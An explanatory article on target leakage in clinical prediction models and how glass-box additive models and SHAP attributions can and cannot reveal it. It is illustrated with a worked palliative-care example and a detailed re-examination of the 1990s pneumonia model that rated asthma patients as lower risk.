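# Glass-box models and SHAP as detectors of target leakage in clinical and tabular prediction

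## What target leakage is, and what glass-box models and SHAP show

Target leakage, or label leakage, occurs when a prediction model's inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available at the time of prediction. For example, a model that forecasts death in hospital leaks if its inputs include a diagnosis of brain death. Such a model does very well on old records but is no use in patient care, because the outcome is already known by the time anyone enters that diagnosis. Leakage is easy to introduce with hospital data because hospitals keep records for treatment and billing, and a table exported for research usually shows each stay as it looked after it ended. Survey and company data can cause leakage in similar ways.

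Developers have two main ways to look for target leakage inside a model. They can build a glass-box model, whose whole calculation a person can read directly. Or, for a model too complicated to read, they can compute feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP is a widely used method for this. Both approaches show which inputs a model relies on, but they don't show when a value entered the record, which usually determines whether it leaked.

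### Features, outcomes and prediction time

A feature is a single input, such as age, a blood pressure reading, or a yes-or-no entry for a diagnosis. The outcome (the "target" or "label" in machine learning) is what the model predicts, such as death before discharge. Prediction time is when someone would use the model, such as when a patient arrives in the emergency department or at six every morning on the ward. The inputs may include only information already in the record at that time.

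In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when staff collect a sample, when the laboratory produces a result and when a clinician can see it. These times may be hours apart. They also warn against treating the final value in a database as what was visible earlier.

Developers commonly report performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a model that predicts death, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only ranking, so a model that overstates everyone's risk can still have a high AUROC.

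The definition of leakage comes from data mining rather than medicine. *Leakage in Data Mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, defines it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether a feature leaks therefore depends on whether its use is legitimate, however strongly or weakly it predicts the target. The longer journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), starts from an explicit statement of what the model is for, so a column may be admissible for one task and not for another. It also offers ways to detect leaks for modellers who had no control over how the data were produced, as is true of most people who work with hospital records.

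The usual advice in clinical work is the "no time machine" rule: use nothing from the future. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (Davis et al., 2023) argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than this, and proposes judging a feature by the cadence, perspective and applicability of the prediction. Roughly, cadence is when and how often the model runs. A blood test from the second day leaks into a score computed once, at admission, but is a fair input to a score recomputed every hour. Perspective is the model's standpoint in time. A model that looks forward from the first evening cannot use the discharge diagnoses, but one that sorts completed stays for an audit can. Applicability concerns the patients and decisions the prediction is meant for. The start of antibiotics is a poor input for a model meant to warn of unsuspected infection, but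 a reasonable one for a model that ranks patients already under treatment by their risk of dying. Whether a feature counts as a leak therefore depends on the prediction, and the paper describes both appropriate and inappropriate leakage in real clinical models.

Papers define "target leakage" differently. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) calls the fault described here "feature-to-target leakage" and uses "target leakage" for something else. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes diagnostic software for R, uses "target leakage" for predictors that carry information about the outcome's definition and "temporal look-ahead leakage" for later laboratory measurements. A single term works better for hospital records because the two categories overlap so much. A discharge diagnosis, for example, is both recorded late and close to the outcome.

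### Outcome proxies, treatment effects and contaminated test sets

An outcome proxy is an input that is a consequence of the outcome, a record of it or part of its definition. Most target leaks in medicine enter through outcome proxies, but a proxy is not the same thing as a leak. The difference is clearest when the proxy is part of the outcome's definition. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) considers illnesses that doctors diagnose by applying a consensus rule to physiological measurements. These measurements are legitimate inputs and are available in time for prediction. But if they are used both as features and, through the rule, to produce the labels, a model can reach high accuracy by reconstructing the rule. Leaking features such as the target itself or a future value, by contrast, are illegitimate whatever the rule.

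In autism screening, the same questionnaire answers can serve as a model's features and, through a scoring rule, determine its label. *Label leakage unmasked* audits models trained on two such questionnaires, the Q-CHAT-10 for toddlers and the AQ-10. The leakage is exact in the toddler data and approximate in the AQ-10 data. With only demographic features, three quite different model families had AUROCs within 0.04 of one another, and the paper concludes that the features, not the type of model, limit performance. It adds that the label is a screening result rather than a confirmed diagnosis, so even a model without leakage would not be predicting confirmed autism.

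A treatment effect in the records is a true pattern that exists because some patients received different care. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Asthma is in the patient's history on arrival, so the feature is not a leak. The pattern would also hold in new patients as long as doctors kept treating them the same way, but it becomes dangerous when the model decides who gets the treatment. Yang and colleagues class this as a causal issue, separate from availability leakage. A leaking model will not reach its measured accuracy in use. A model that has learned a treatment effect may be as accurate as measured, but only at predicting what happens under existing care, and a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

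Yang and colleagues focus mainly on a case between these. A doctor who suspects that a patient is deteriorating orders a test, and the model uses that order as a feature. The order is already in the record when the model runs, so timestamp checks will always pass it. Yet the model's prediction may only reflect what the doctor already suspects, and its performance is no evidence that it would have detected anything before the order.

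The word "leakage" also commonly covers a different fault, contamination between training and test data. Every column may be legitimate, but the test data are not kept separate from the training data. The same patient appears in both sets, or the developer chooses the features, fills in missing values or rescales the data before setting the test cases aside. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) reviews taxonomies of leakage, including that of Kapoor and Narayanan, whose survey of earlier reviews counted more than 290 affected papers in 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish failure to separate training and test data, use of illegitimate features, and use of a test set that does not come from the population of interest. Apicella and colleagues object that the last of these is a biased evaluation and involves no leak of knowledge. They also give an example of severe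 contamination, a prominent 2017 study of suicidal thoughts in young people, since retracted, whose model had no predictive power after other researchers corrected its feature selection.

The two faults call for different kinds of inspection. An analyst can often find contamination by reading the program, because the order of the steps is visible in the code. One group that Apicella and colleagues cite used software to do this and detected leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available programs. Apicella and colleagues object that the code alone does not reveal the task, and that some of the detected patterns may be legitimate for the task at hand. A leaked feature is harder to find in the code, because a line that loads a column of diagnosis codes looks the same whether the hospital recorded the codes at admission or weeks after the patient died.

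### Why a held-out test set does not expose a leaked feature

The standard protection against overestimating a model's performance is a held-out test set. The developer sets aside some of the cases, fits the model to the rest and measures performance on the cases set aside. This works well against memorisation of the training cases but not against a leaked feature, because the leaked column is in the test cases too, filled in by the same people at the same late date. The measured AUROC is a fair estimate of performance on further rows from the same finished table, but not of performance at the bedside, where the leaked column has not yet been filled in.

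*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives an example in which a research team collects most of its positive cases from one source and most of its negative cases from another, then numbers the patients source by source. A low patient number then predicts the disease. If the team splits the patients at random, the pattern appears in both the training and test data, so the test confirms it. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* describes the same failure in radiology, where experts write notes while labeling images as diseased or healthy, and the model receives those notes along with the images. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out share through the data, still overestimates performance because every rotation includes the notes, while new images come without them.

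Stricter splitting does not help either. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, which become final only after discharge. They split the admissions by date and removed from the validation and test sets any patient who was also in the training set. This is better practice than a random split and prevents contamination by repeated patients, but the models still reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976 on the test set.

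External validation, which tests a finished model on data from another place or period, is generally a stronger check, but it exposes a leak only if the second hospital records the feature differently or not at all. If both hospitals export completed stays, both datasets contain the leak. Testing the model on the record as it stood at prediction time does expose it. Yang and colleagues recommend reconstructing that earlier record and freezing it, but this is impossible with many research databases because they keep only the last version of each entry.

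### Additive models and shape functions

If the scores do not give a leak away, the next place to look is the model. A generalized additive model, or GAM, is easy to inspect because it calculates risk by adding up one separate term for each feature. The GA2M adds a limited number of terms for pairs of features. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

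g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, so E[y] is the probability of death. The link function g converts that probability to a scale on which the features' contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, this scale is normally the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50% and about −2.2 at 10%. The constant β₀ is the starting score. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that gives the contribution of feature j at each of its values and averages zero. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

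The fitting procedure first finds the best GAM. It then ranks every possible pair of features by how much of the GAM's remaining error the pair would explain, and keeps the top few. The developer chooses how many to keep by cross-validation. For Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, which had 46 features and 1,035 possible pairs, the procedure kept ten pairs, so the whole model can be shown as 56 plots and a constant. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used implementation of the same idea, builds the curves from many small decision trees.

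In the pneumonia model, the shape function for age contributes about −0.25 to the risk score below age 50 and about +0.35 from age 85. Leaving aside any pair terms that involve age, this difference of 0.60 in log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, whatever the patient's other values. Error bars from 100 refits on resampled data show where the curve is unstable. Because the terms are separate, a developer who distrusts one can delete it or redraw it by hand without changing the others.

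All this makes surprising patterns easy to see. The asthma term in Caruana and colleagues' model surprises anyone with medical training because it lowers the predicted risk of death from pneumonia. But a leaked feature often shifts the predicted risk in the direction a clinician would expect. Cancer raises it steeply in the same model, which is medically plausible. A code for palliative care would also raise it steeply, and would seem just as plausible to a reader who asks only whether the curve makes medical sense. The step for the leaked code may be suspiciously tall, but the plot gives no other clue. To recognize the leak, the reader has to know who records the code and when.

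### Shapley values and the SHAP summary plot

Models built from hundreds of interacting trees, or from neural networks, have no separate terms to inspect, but SHAP can still give each feature a contribution to the model's output for a single patient. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, using a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who won them jointly. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one patient and its average output.

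Let the model have p features, and let v(S) be its average output when the features in a set S have this patient's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the data. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when the patient's value of j becomes known, given that the values in S are known already. That change may depend on what is in S, and the first bracket takes care of this: it is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. So one can imagine revealing the patient's values one by one in random order, noting how far the output moves when j's turn comes, and averaging over all the orders. With two features there are only two orders,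 and

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

The SHAP values for one patient always add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output. For a model with 46 features, the formula includes about 35 trillion sets of other features for each feature, so software approximates the values or, for tree models, uses the structure of the trees to compute them faster.

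In a GAM, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the order in which features are added, so its Shapley value equals its shape function at the patient's value, provided both use averages over the same data. SHAP and a glass-box model therefore show the same thing where both apply. However, the shape functions are the whole model, while SHAP values summarise a calculation that remains hidden, and they divide credit among similar features.

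A SHAP summary plot shows SHAP values for many patients. Each row is a feature, and each dot in the row is a patient. A dot lies to the right if the feature raised the model's output for that patient and to the left if it lowered it. Its colour shows whether the feature's own value was high or low. The rows are usually sorted by mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's SHAP values across all patients, ignoring sign. Authors often publish only this average, in a bar chart of the top ten or twenty features, and call it feature importance.

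### A palliative-care code in 1,000 admissions

A small example shows what that average can hide. Suppose 100 of 1,000 admissions end in death, and the finished records contain a palliative-care code for 60 of the patients who die and 9 of those who survive. A model uses this code as its only feature and outputs log-odds.

| | Died | Survived | Log-odds of death | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
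| Code recorded (69 patients) | 60 | 9 | 1.90 | +4.66 |
| No code (931 patients) | 40 | 891 | −3.10 | −0.35 |

The log-odds of death are ln(60/9) in the top row and ln(40/891) in the bottom row, and they average about −2.76 over all 1,000 patients. With a single feature, a patient's SHAP value is their log-odds minus that average, so it is about +4.66 with the code and −0.35 without it. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.069 × 4.66 + 0.931 × 0.35, or about 0.64. The odds of death are nearly 150 times as high with the code as without it. An effect this large is plausible, since Ramadan and colleagues found an odds ratio of 98 for the corresponding code in real admissions.

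The model has an AUROC of about 0.80 on finished records. If it is run on the first evening of each stay, before anybody has entered a code, every patient gets the score in the bottom row, a risk of about 4%. The true rate is 10%, and the AUROC is 0.5.

An ordinary feature that half the patients have and that shifts the log-odds by 1.4 has a SHAP value of +0.70 or −0.70 for each patient, so its mean absolute value is 0.70. In an additive model that contains both features with these effects, the ordinary feature ranks above the leak, even though it is a much weaker predictor. At the same death rate, it would reach an AUROC of only about 0.66 by itself.

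This happens because the average depends on how common a feature is as well as on the size of its effect. If a share q of patients have a feature that shifts the log-odds by d, the mean absolute SHAP value is 2q(1 − q)d. The factor 2q(1 − q) is 0.5 for a feature that half the patients have and 0.13 for one that 6.9% have. A code with the same very large effect but only five carriers in 1,000 would average 0.05, the same as a feature that half the patients have and that shifts the log-odds by only 0.1. In a model with several dozen features, the code would rank too low to appear in most published charts.

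The SHAP ranking also depends on the scale, which papers do not always state. If the two single-feature models output probabilities instead of log-odds, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.11 for the code and 0.06 for the ordinary feature, so the leaking code ranks first. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a feature is harmless, and a high rank can partly reflect the choice of scale. The full summary plot is more useful than the bar chart, provided it includes the code's row, because it shows 69 dots far to the right and 931 clustered just left of zero. Sorting the features by their largest value for any single patient is better still. On the log-odds scale, this puts the code first, at 4.66 against 0.70, which gives someone who knows how the hospital's coders work a reason to ask when they enter it.

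## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risk

The asthma pattern came from a mid-1990s project to cut the cost of treating pneumonia. The disease led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Patients with mild cases could be treated more cheaply and comfortably at home, so researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted a model that could identify these patients before a doctor decided whether to admit them. One of the models they trained contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

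Caruana and colleagues published the account of that rule in 2015, about twenty years later. Rich Caruana had worked on the project's neural nets, so he was well placed to give it. But three of the project's papers from the 1990s contain no asthma rule and do not mention intensive care as an explanation for one. They describe the data and models closely enough to test several parts of the 2015 account.

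### Hospital records and an assumption about home care

The project's main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including asthma, with a known or suspected link to death from pneumonia. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

All these patients had been in hospital, so no model could learn from them what happens to patients at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) warned that building a model from these records means assuming that inpatients with a very low death rate would do no worse as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997. They added that the ideal data would come from sending patients home or to hospital at random,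 which would be unethical. As one alternative, they suggested a trial that gave only some doctors, chosen at random, access to the model.

Ambrosino and colleagues used a rule learner, which searches records for rules of the form "if these findings, then this outcome". One rule rated patients as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. A second program chose which rules to keep. When it penalized rating a patient who died as low risk 30 times as heavily as rating a survivor as high risk, the rules rated 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk. Of those patients, 15 died, which was about the 1% death rate that the project's clinicians wanted. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side, so other rules could override a rule about asthma.

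### The asthma rule and the neural nets

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner produced the asthma rule on one of the project's pneumonia datasets. They explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A model that rated them as low risk could have recommended sending them home.

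The project's most accurate models were neural nets, which made them strong candidates for a planned clinical trial, but the team decided they were too dangerous to use. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the nets had "certainly" learned it too. The team could have dealt with asthma itself, for example by retraining the nets without asthma patients or the asthma column. But the nets might have learned similar patterns about other groups, such as pregnant women, and nobody could inspect the nets to find out. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

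The claim about the nets was an inference. Caruana and colleagues report no check of it, and their 2015 comparison of models does not include a neural net. Cooper and colleagues reported no check in 1997 either, although they remarked that it is difficult to inspect a trained net to see what it has learned. The inference is reasonable, because their net took all 46 variables as inputs, including asthma. The team could have tested it without reading the net's weights, by running every patient through the net twice, once with asthma and once without, and averaging the change in predicted risk. This would have settled the question about asthma but not the team's larger worry about patterns nobody had thought to test.

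The intensive care explanation is less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests. Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and none of the 46 variables records it. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma to hospital more readily than others. In that case, the asthma patients in the dataset would have had milder pneumonia on average, and fewer of them would have died even with ordinary treatment. Under either explanation, their low death rate in hospital is a poor guide to how they would do at home.

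### How much accuracy the team gave up

Caruana and colleagues report that the nets beat logistic regression on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one and a gap of about 0.02 on the other. The larger gap matches figures in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where the best net scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. This was a separate study of 2,287 patients, including people treated at home. Its outcome included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock, as well as death.

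The score of 0.774 understates how well logistic regression could do on those data. The same procedure scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients and 0.828 on 1,200, and fell to 0.774 only with the full 1,601. The paper suggests that the variable selection method may have caused the drop. Even on this dataset, the one with the wide margin, a readable set of 35 rules came close to the best net. It scored 0.851 on the same test patients, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Neither the 35 rules nor the logistic regression used asthma as a variable, which makes it more likely that the asthma rule came from the inpatient data.

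Choosing logistic regression sacrificed very little accuracy on the inpatient data. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by having each select a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, then counting how many of them had died. For every share from 10% to 60%, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of one another. They estimated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients, and far more in most comparisons, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other models. The comparison may have slightly favored logistic regression, because its developers had screened its variables on all 14,199 patients, including the test cases. The paper discloses this contamination between training and test data in a footnote.

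*A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used the same 14,199 patients to derive a scoring rule for doctors. The rule, which became known as the Pneumonia Severity Index, is based on logistic regression and sorts patients into five classes.

In 2005, however, Cooper and colleagues still presented a neural net as their best model and estimated that hospitals could save about $1.5 billion a year by using it to decide whom to admit. Doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 test patients whom the net classified as suitable for home treatment, and the estimate assumes that these 132 would have done just as well at home. The paper states this assumption, but it does not mention the asthma rule or the decision not to use neural nets on patients.

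### The model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues went back to the inpatient data with newer methods, and with the same division into training and test patients. Of the 14,199 patients, 10.86% had died. The paper reports these AUROCs for the pneumonia data and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
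|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many simple models into one that is hard to read. The GA2M did better than either on pneumonia and matched LogitBoost on readmission, so on these tasks using a readable model sacrificed practically no performance. On pneumonia, the GA2M's AUROC was only 0.0144 higher than logistic regression's, and most of that gain came from fitting curves to continuous measurements. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had defined, such as ages 55 to 63. When the GA2M used the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

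In the GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain surprisingly lowered the predicted risk of death, as asthma did. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating this before removing or editing the terms. They offer no evidence on how the hospitals treated these patients.

The plot of the chest pain term is the same whatever the column means, so interpreting it requires knowing how the variable was defined. The 2015 paper lists it as "history of chest pain", which suggests past heart trouble. Cooper and colleagues' 1997 list has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause, and this appears to be the same variable. Past heart trouble might well bring a patient faster care. If the column instead records a current symptom of pneumonia, the effect might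 have a different explanation, for instance that the pain sends people to hospital earlier in the illness.

### Zeros that stood for unmeasured values

In the model's curve for heart rate, the predicted risk was high at very low and very high values, as one would expect, but hardly varied between 40 and 120 beats a minute. This led Caruana and colleagues to check the records, and they found that no patient had a heart rate in that range. The database stored a zero if staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal, and 91% of patients had a zero.

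This is a success for a readable model, since its developers went back to the records after seeing the odd shape of one curve. But a footnote to the table of variables in Cooper and colleagues' 1997 paper had already explained that the database stores both normal values and values missing from the medical record as zero, so they can't be told apart. Caruana co-wrote both papers. Anyone who had read that footnote with the new model in mind would have known about the gap before seeing the curve.

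The zeros also limit what a reader can conclude from other curves. Blood urea nitrogen is a laboratory measure that rises when the kidneys fail, among other causes. The GA2M gives patients with a zero for it a lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. That may be so, but the zeros also include patients whose test result was normal. Those patients would have a lower risk anyway, and the curve cannot separate them from patients who were not tested.

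If a hospital entered a new patient's true heart rate of 80, the model would predict risk from a part of the curve that no training patient's data had shaped. Caruana and colleagues say it is unclear what risk the model should predict in that range. To avoid this problem, the hospital would have to replace every normal reading with zero before running the model.

### Editing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to correct the asthma term by hand. A developer can delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

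The paper shows the asthma term only as a small plot, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a patient's other values put the risk of death at 10%, and asthma subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds. The model then predicts a risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term restores 10%, and redrawing it at +0.3 gives 13%. The records include no patients treated at home, so they cannot be used to tell which of these is right for such a patient. The size of the new term has to come from medical judgement or other data.

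Unlike deleting a term, removing the asthma column and retraining the model means that the terms for related features can change and take over part of asthma's effect. The dataset includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, and either might partly stand in for asthma. One repair the team had considered for the neural nets, leaving out the asthma feature, has this weakness.

Deletion does not completely remove asthma from this model. One of the 46 variables is the number of diseases a patient has, and Cooper and colleagues' 1997 table lists asthma among the ten conditions counted. A patient with asthma and no other illness therefore has a count of one instead of zero, which raises the predicted risk in the GA2M. The plot of the asthma term leaves out this increase, so for such a patient it makes asthma look more protective than it is in the model as a whole. The full effect is the sum of the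 two terms and any pair terms that involve either variable.

### Readmission, with 3,956 features

The pneumonia model is small enough to read in full, but the readmission model in the same paper has more than 4,400 terms, too many to read in full. It predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, as 8.91% did. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Each patient had 3,956 features, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays.

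The paper does not go through all of these terms. It shows the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, two at very high risk and one at about average risk. For the first patient, with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were counts of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. For the second, all six were drugs from the last stay, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment. These explanations make medical sense, but they are a tiny sample of the model, and a leak that affected a few hundred other patients would not have appeared in them.

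A leak could be hard to see even among the terms that did appear. A count of recent hospital stays is a fair input if it is fixed on the day of discharge. If it is calculated from the database months later, it may include the readmission that the model is meant to predict. The plot would slope upwards in both cases. Nothing in the paper suggests that such a leak occurred, and an AUROC of 0.78 is not suspiciously high.

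The age curve had an oddity that is easy to miss on a plot of the whole age range. Age had little effect on readmission over most of the range, and even at 90 and above it added only 0.03 to the risk score. But an enlarged plot of the first two years showed that babies up to two months old had a score of −0.04, a bigger shift than for the oldest patients. At 3 to 15 months the score was slightly above zero. The low score for the youngest babies is partly due to how the hospital data define a readmission. A baby born in the hospital already counts as a patient, so any hospital stay in the 30 days after going home is a readmission. Most newborns are healthy when they leave, and the hospital would not discharge those at risk. The low score is therefore accurate for these records, but it reflects birth and discharge more than the effect of age on illness.

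### Whether the asthma pattern is target leakage

The pattern reflects the effect of treatment on recorded outcomes. It is not a leak in the usual sense, because asthma is known on arrival. The negative asthma term would be correct for an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care, and making it positive would worsen the forecast.

The problem is the recorded outcome, which is death under hospital care, while the admission decision depends on the risk of death at home. This mismatch affects every term in the model to some degree, and it was large enough for someone to notice in the case of asthma. The asthma effect could be called leakage, because asthma predicts which patients will probably get intensive care, and that care begins after the admission decision. But a doctor could make the same prediction from what is known on arrival. Rebuilding each record as it stood on arrival, the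 usual remedy for leakage, would have left asthma in the data, and it would still have predicted survival.

The measurements in the same dataset are a more likely source of target leakage. Cooper and colleagues state that the clinical findings are the most abnormal values from the first 48 hours in hospital. A model meant to advise on admission cannot have a blood pressure reading from the second day. If a patient's condition collapses that day, the inputs reflect the collapse, and the patient is also more likely to die. Ambrosino and colleagues describe the variables as ones that emergency doctors typically have available, but those doctors would have only an early blood pressure reading, not the worst one over two days.

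Some of the project's own researchers were stricter about which data a model could use as inputs. In *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell worked with the same 14,199 patients but treated laboratory results as unavailable until after admission. Their neural net took only 30 basic measurements as inputs, such as age, sex and pulse. During training, it learned to predict the laboratory results alongside the risk of death, so it could learn from later information without needing it for a new patient. The GA2M of 2015, by contrast, takes laboratory results as inputs, and its paper does not discuss the 48-hour window.

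The published results do not show how much the later values helped. Among the half of patients whom the 30-input net rated safest, 3.6% died. For the net with all the variables in Cooper and colleagues' 1997 comparison, the figure averaged 2.1% over repeated splits of the data. But that net was trained on nearly ten times as many patients, and some laboratory results would have been available in the emergency department anyway. A reader could not detect the later values from the curves either, because the GA2M raises the risk steeply for very low blood pressure and for high fever whether the reading came from the first hour or the second day.

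The later study of 2,287 patients controlled the timing of its inputs more carefully. Cooper and colleagues used the first vital signs and laboratory results available after a patient arrived. They used the length and cost of the hospital stay only as extra outputs, because these are future measurements. But the inputs still included whether the patient was intubated, meaning that staff had put a tube into the windpipe, usually to support breathing. Intubation is an outcome proxy because respiratory failure was part of the outcome. It may have been known in time for some patients, but doctors don't need a model to decide whether an intubated patient can go home.

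### Whether clinicians needed a model to find it

A simple table would have been enough to show the asthma pattern, because the rule has only one condition and is equivalent to a comparison of death rates with and without asthma. Cooper and colleagues report that, to choose variables for the logistic regression, its developers tested every yes-or-no variable against death in all 14,199 patients. That test requires counting deaths among patients with and without asthma. Anyone who looked at those counts and knew that asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous could have pointed out the problem.

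The clinicians also knew about the general problem, since the project's 1995 and 1997 papers warned that inpatients might do worse at home. But the papers did not name a disease for which this might be true. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule drew attention to asthma. The model helped by producing a claim about a particular disease that people could recognize as implausible.

Caruana and colleagues say that the original project had not recognized the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain, even though it had two kinds of readable model to inspect, rules and logistic regression. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules each, and a single variable could often appear in many of them. A GA2M shows each feature's main effect in one plot, which makes an effect in a surprising direction much easier to spot. A table of death rates would have been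 even easier to read, but it might not have revealed the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain, because a feature that raises risk in the raw death rates can lower it in a model that adjusts for age and other illnesses, or the reverse.

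## Treatment effects and recording habits found in other hospital data

Odd curves like those in the pneumonia model also appear in models trained on intensive care and pediatric data. Rich Caruana and several groups of collaborators trained EBMs and similar additive models on these records and looked for curves that made no medical sense. They attributed most of what they found to treatment effects or to recording artefacts, which are patterns caused by how staff or software enter data, and they reported no target leaks.

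### What an odd curve suggests

The lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) attribute jumps at round numbers "almost always" to human, social or policy effects. For example, a hospital may treat patients differently from age 80, although nothing in the body changes abruptly at that age. An auditor can test for such a policy by checking whether treatment changes at the same value. Staff may also cause a jump by rounding their readings, in which case a histogram would show patients clustered at multiples of ten.

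A dip where risk should rise suggests that the sickest patients received more effective treatment than those slightly less sick. The auditor should count the patients before checking the treatment records, because a few patients who survived by chance can produce a dip, and so can noise. In one curve from Caruana's slides, noise added to protect privacy makes a value of 80 look safer than 77 or 82.

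A spike or dip at one exact value suggests missing data, since many programs fill blank entries with the average of the recorded ones. This is the easiest cause to confirm because the auditor needs no medical knowledge to count the patients with exactly that value and compare the table with the original records.

When a known risk factor appears to protect patients, as asthma did, the likely explanation is that patients with it received extra care or were admitted when less ill. Hospital records alone are seldom enough to tell which.

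### Jumps and dips at treatment thresholds

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues searched for jumps and dips automatically. The study first appeared in 2022 as a preprint, *Death by Round Numbers*. They trained EBMs to predict death in the 1980s pneumonia data and in three versions of MIMIC, a public database of patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The three versions contributed 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays, all including intensive care.

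To test a jump at a threshold tⱼ, they replaced that part of the curve with a straight line between the neighboring thresholds:

f̃(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + [(x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)] × (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁)

Here y is the height of the curve at each threshold. The test statistic is the log-likelihood of the patients' outcomes under the original curve minus their log-likelihood under the straightened one, so a positive value favors the jump. The test is probably biased towards finding jumps, because training fitted the original curve to these outcomes and the straightened curve is not refitted. A second test finds points where a curve changes direction and keeps only humps, because a valley usually marks the healthy range. For both tests, the researchers refitted the model on 100 resampled datasets to see how stable the result was.

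They also simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and doctors' adherence to a threshold. When doctors strictly follow a threshold that is too high, risk climbs up to the threshold and then drops suddenly. When they follow it loosely, the drop spreads out and the curve forms a hump. The simulations show that treatment can produce these shapes, but other causes might too.

In the pneumonia data, the risk of death fell once creatinine, a blood marker of kidney failure, rose above 5 mg/dL. The three protective effects from the 2015 model also reappeared: a history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. Lengerich and colleagues found these effects with several types of model, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the EBM. The team attributes all of the effects to treatment, again without treatment records for these patients.

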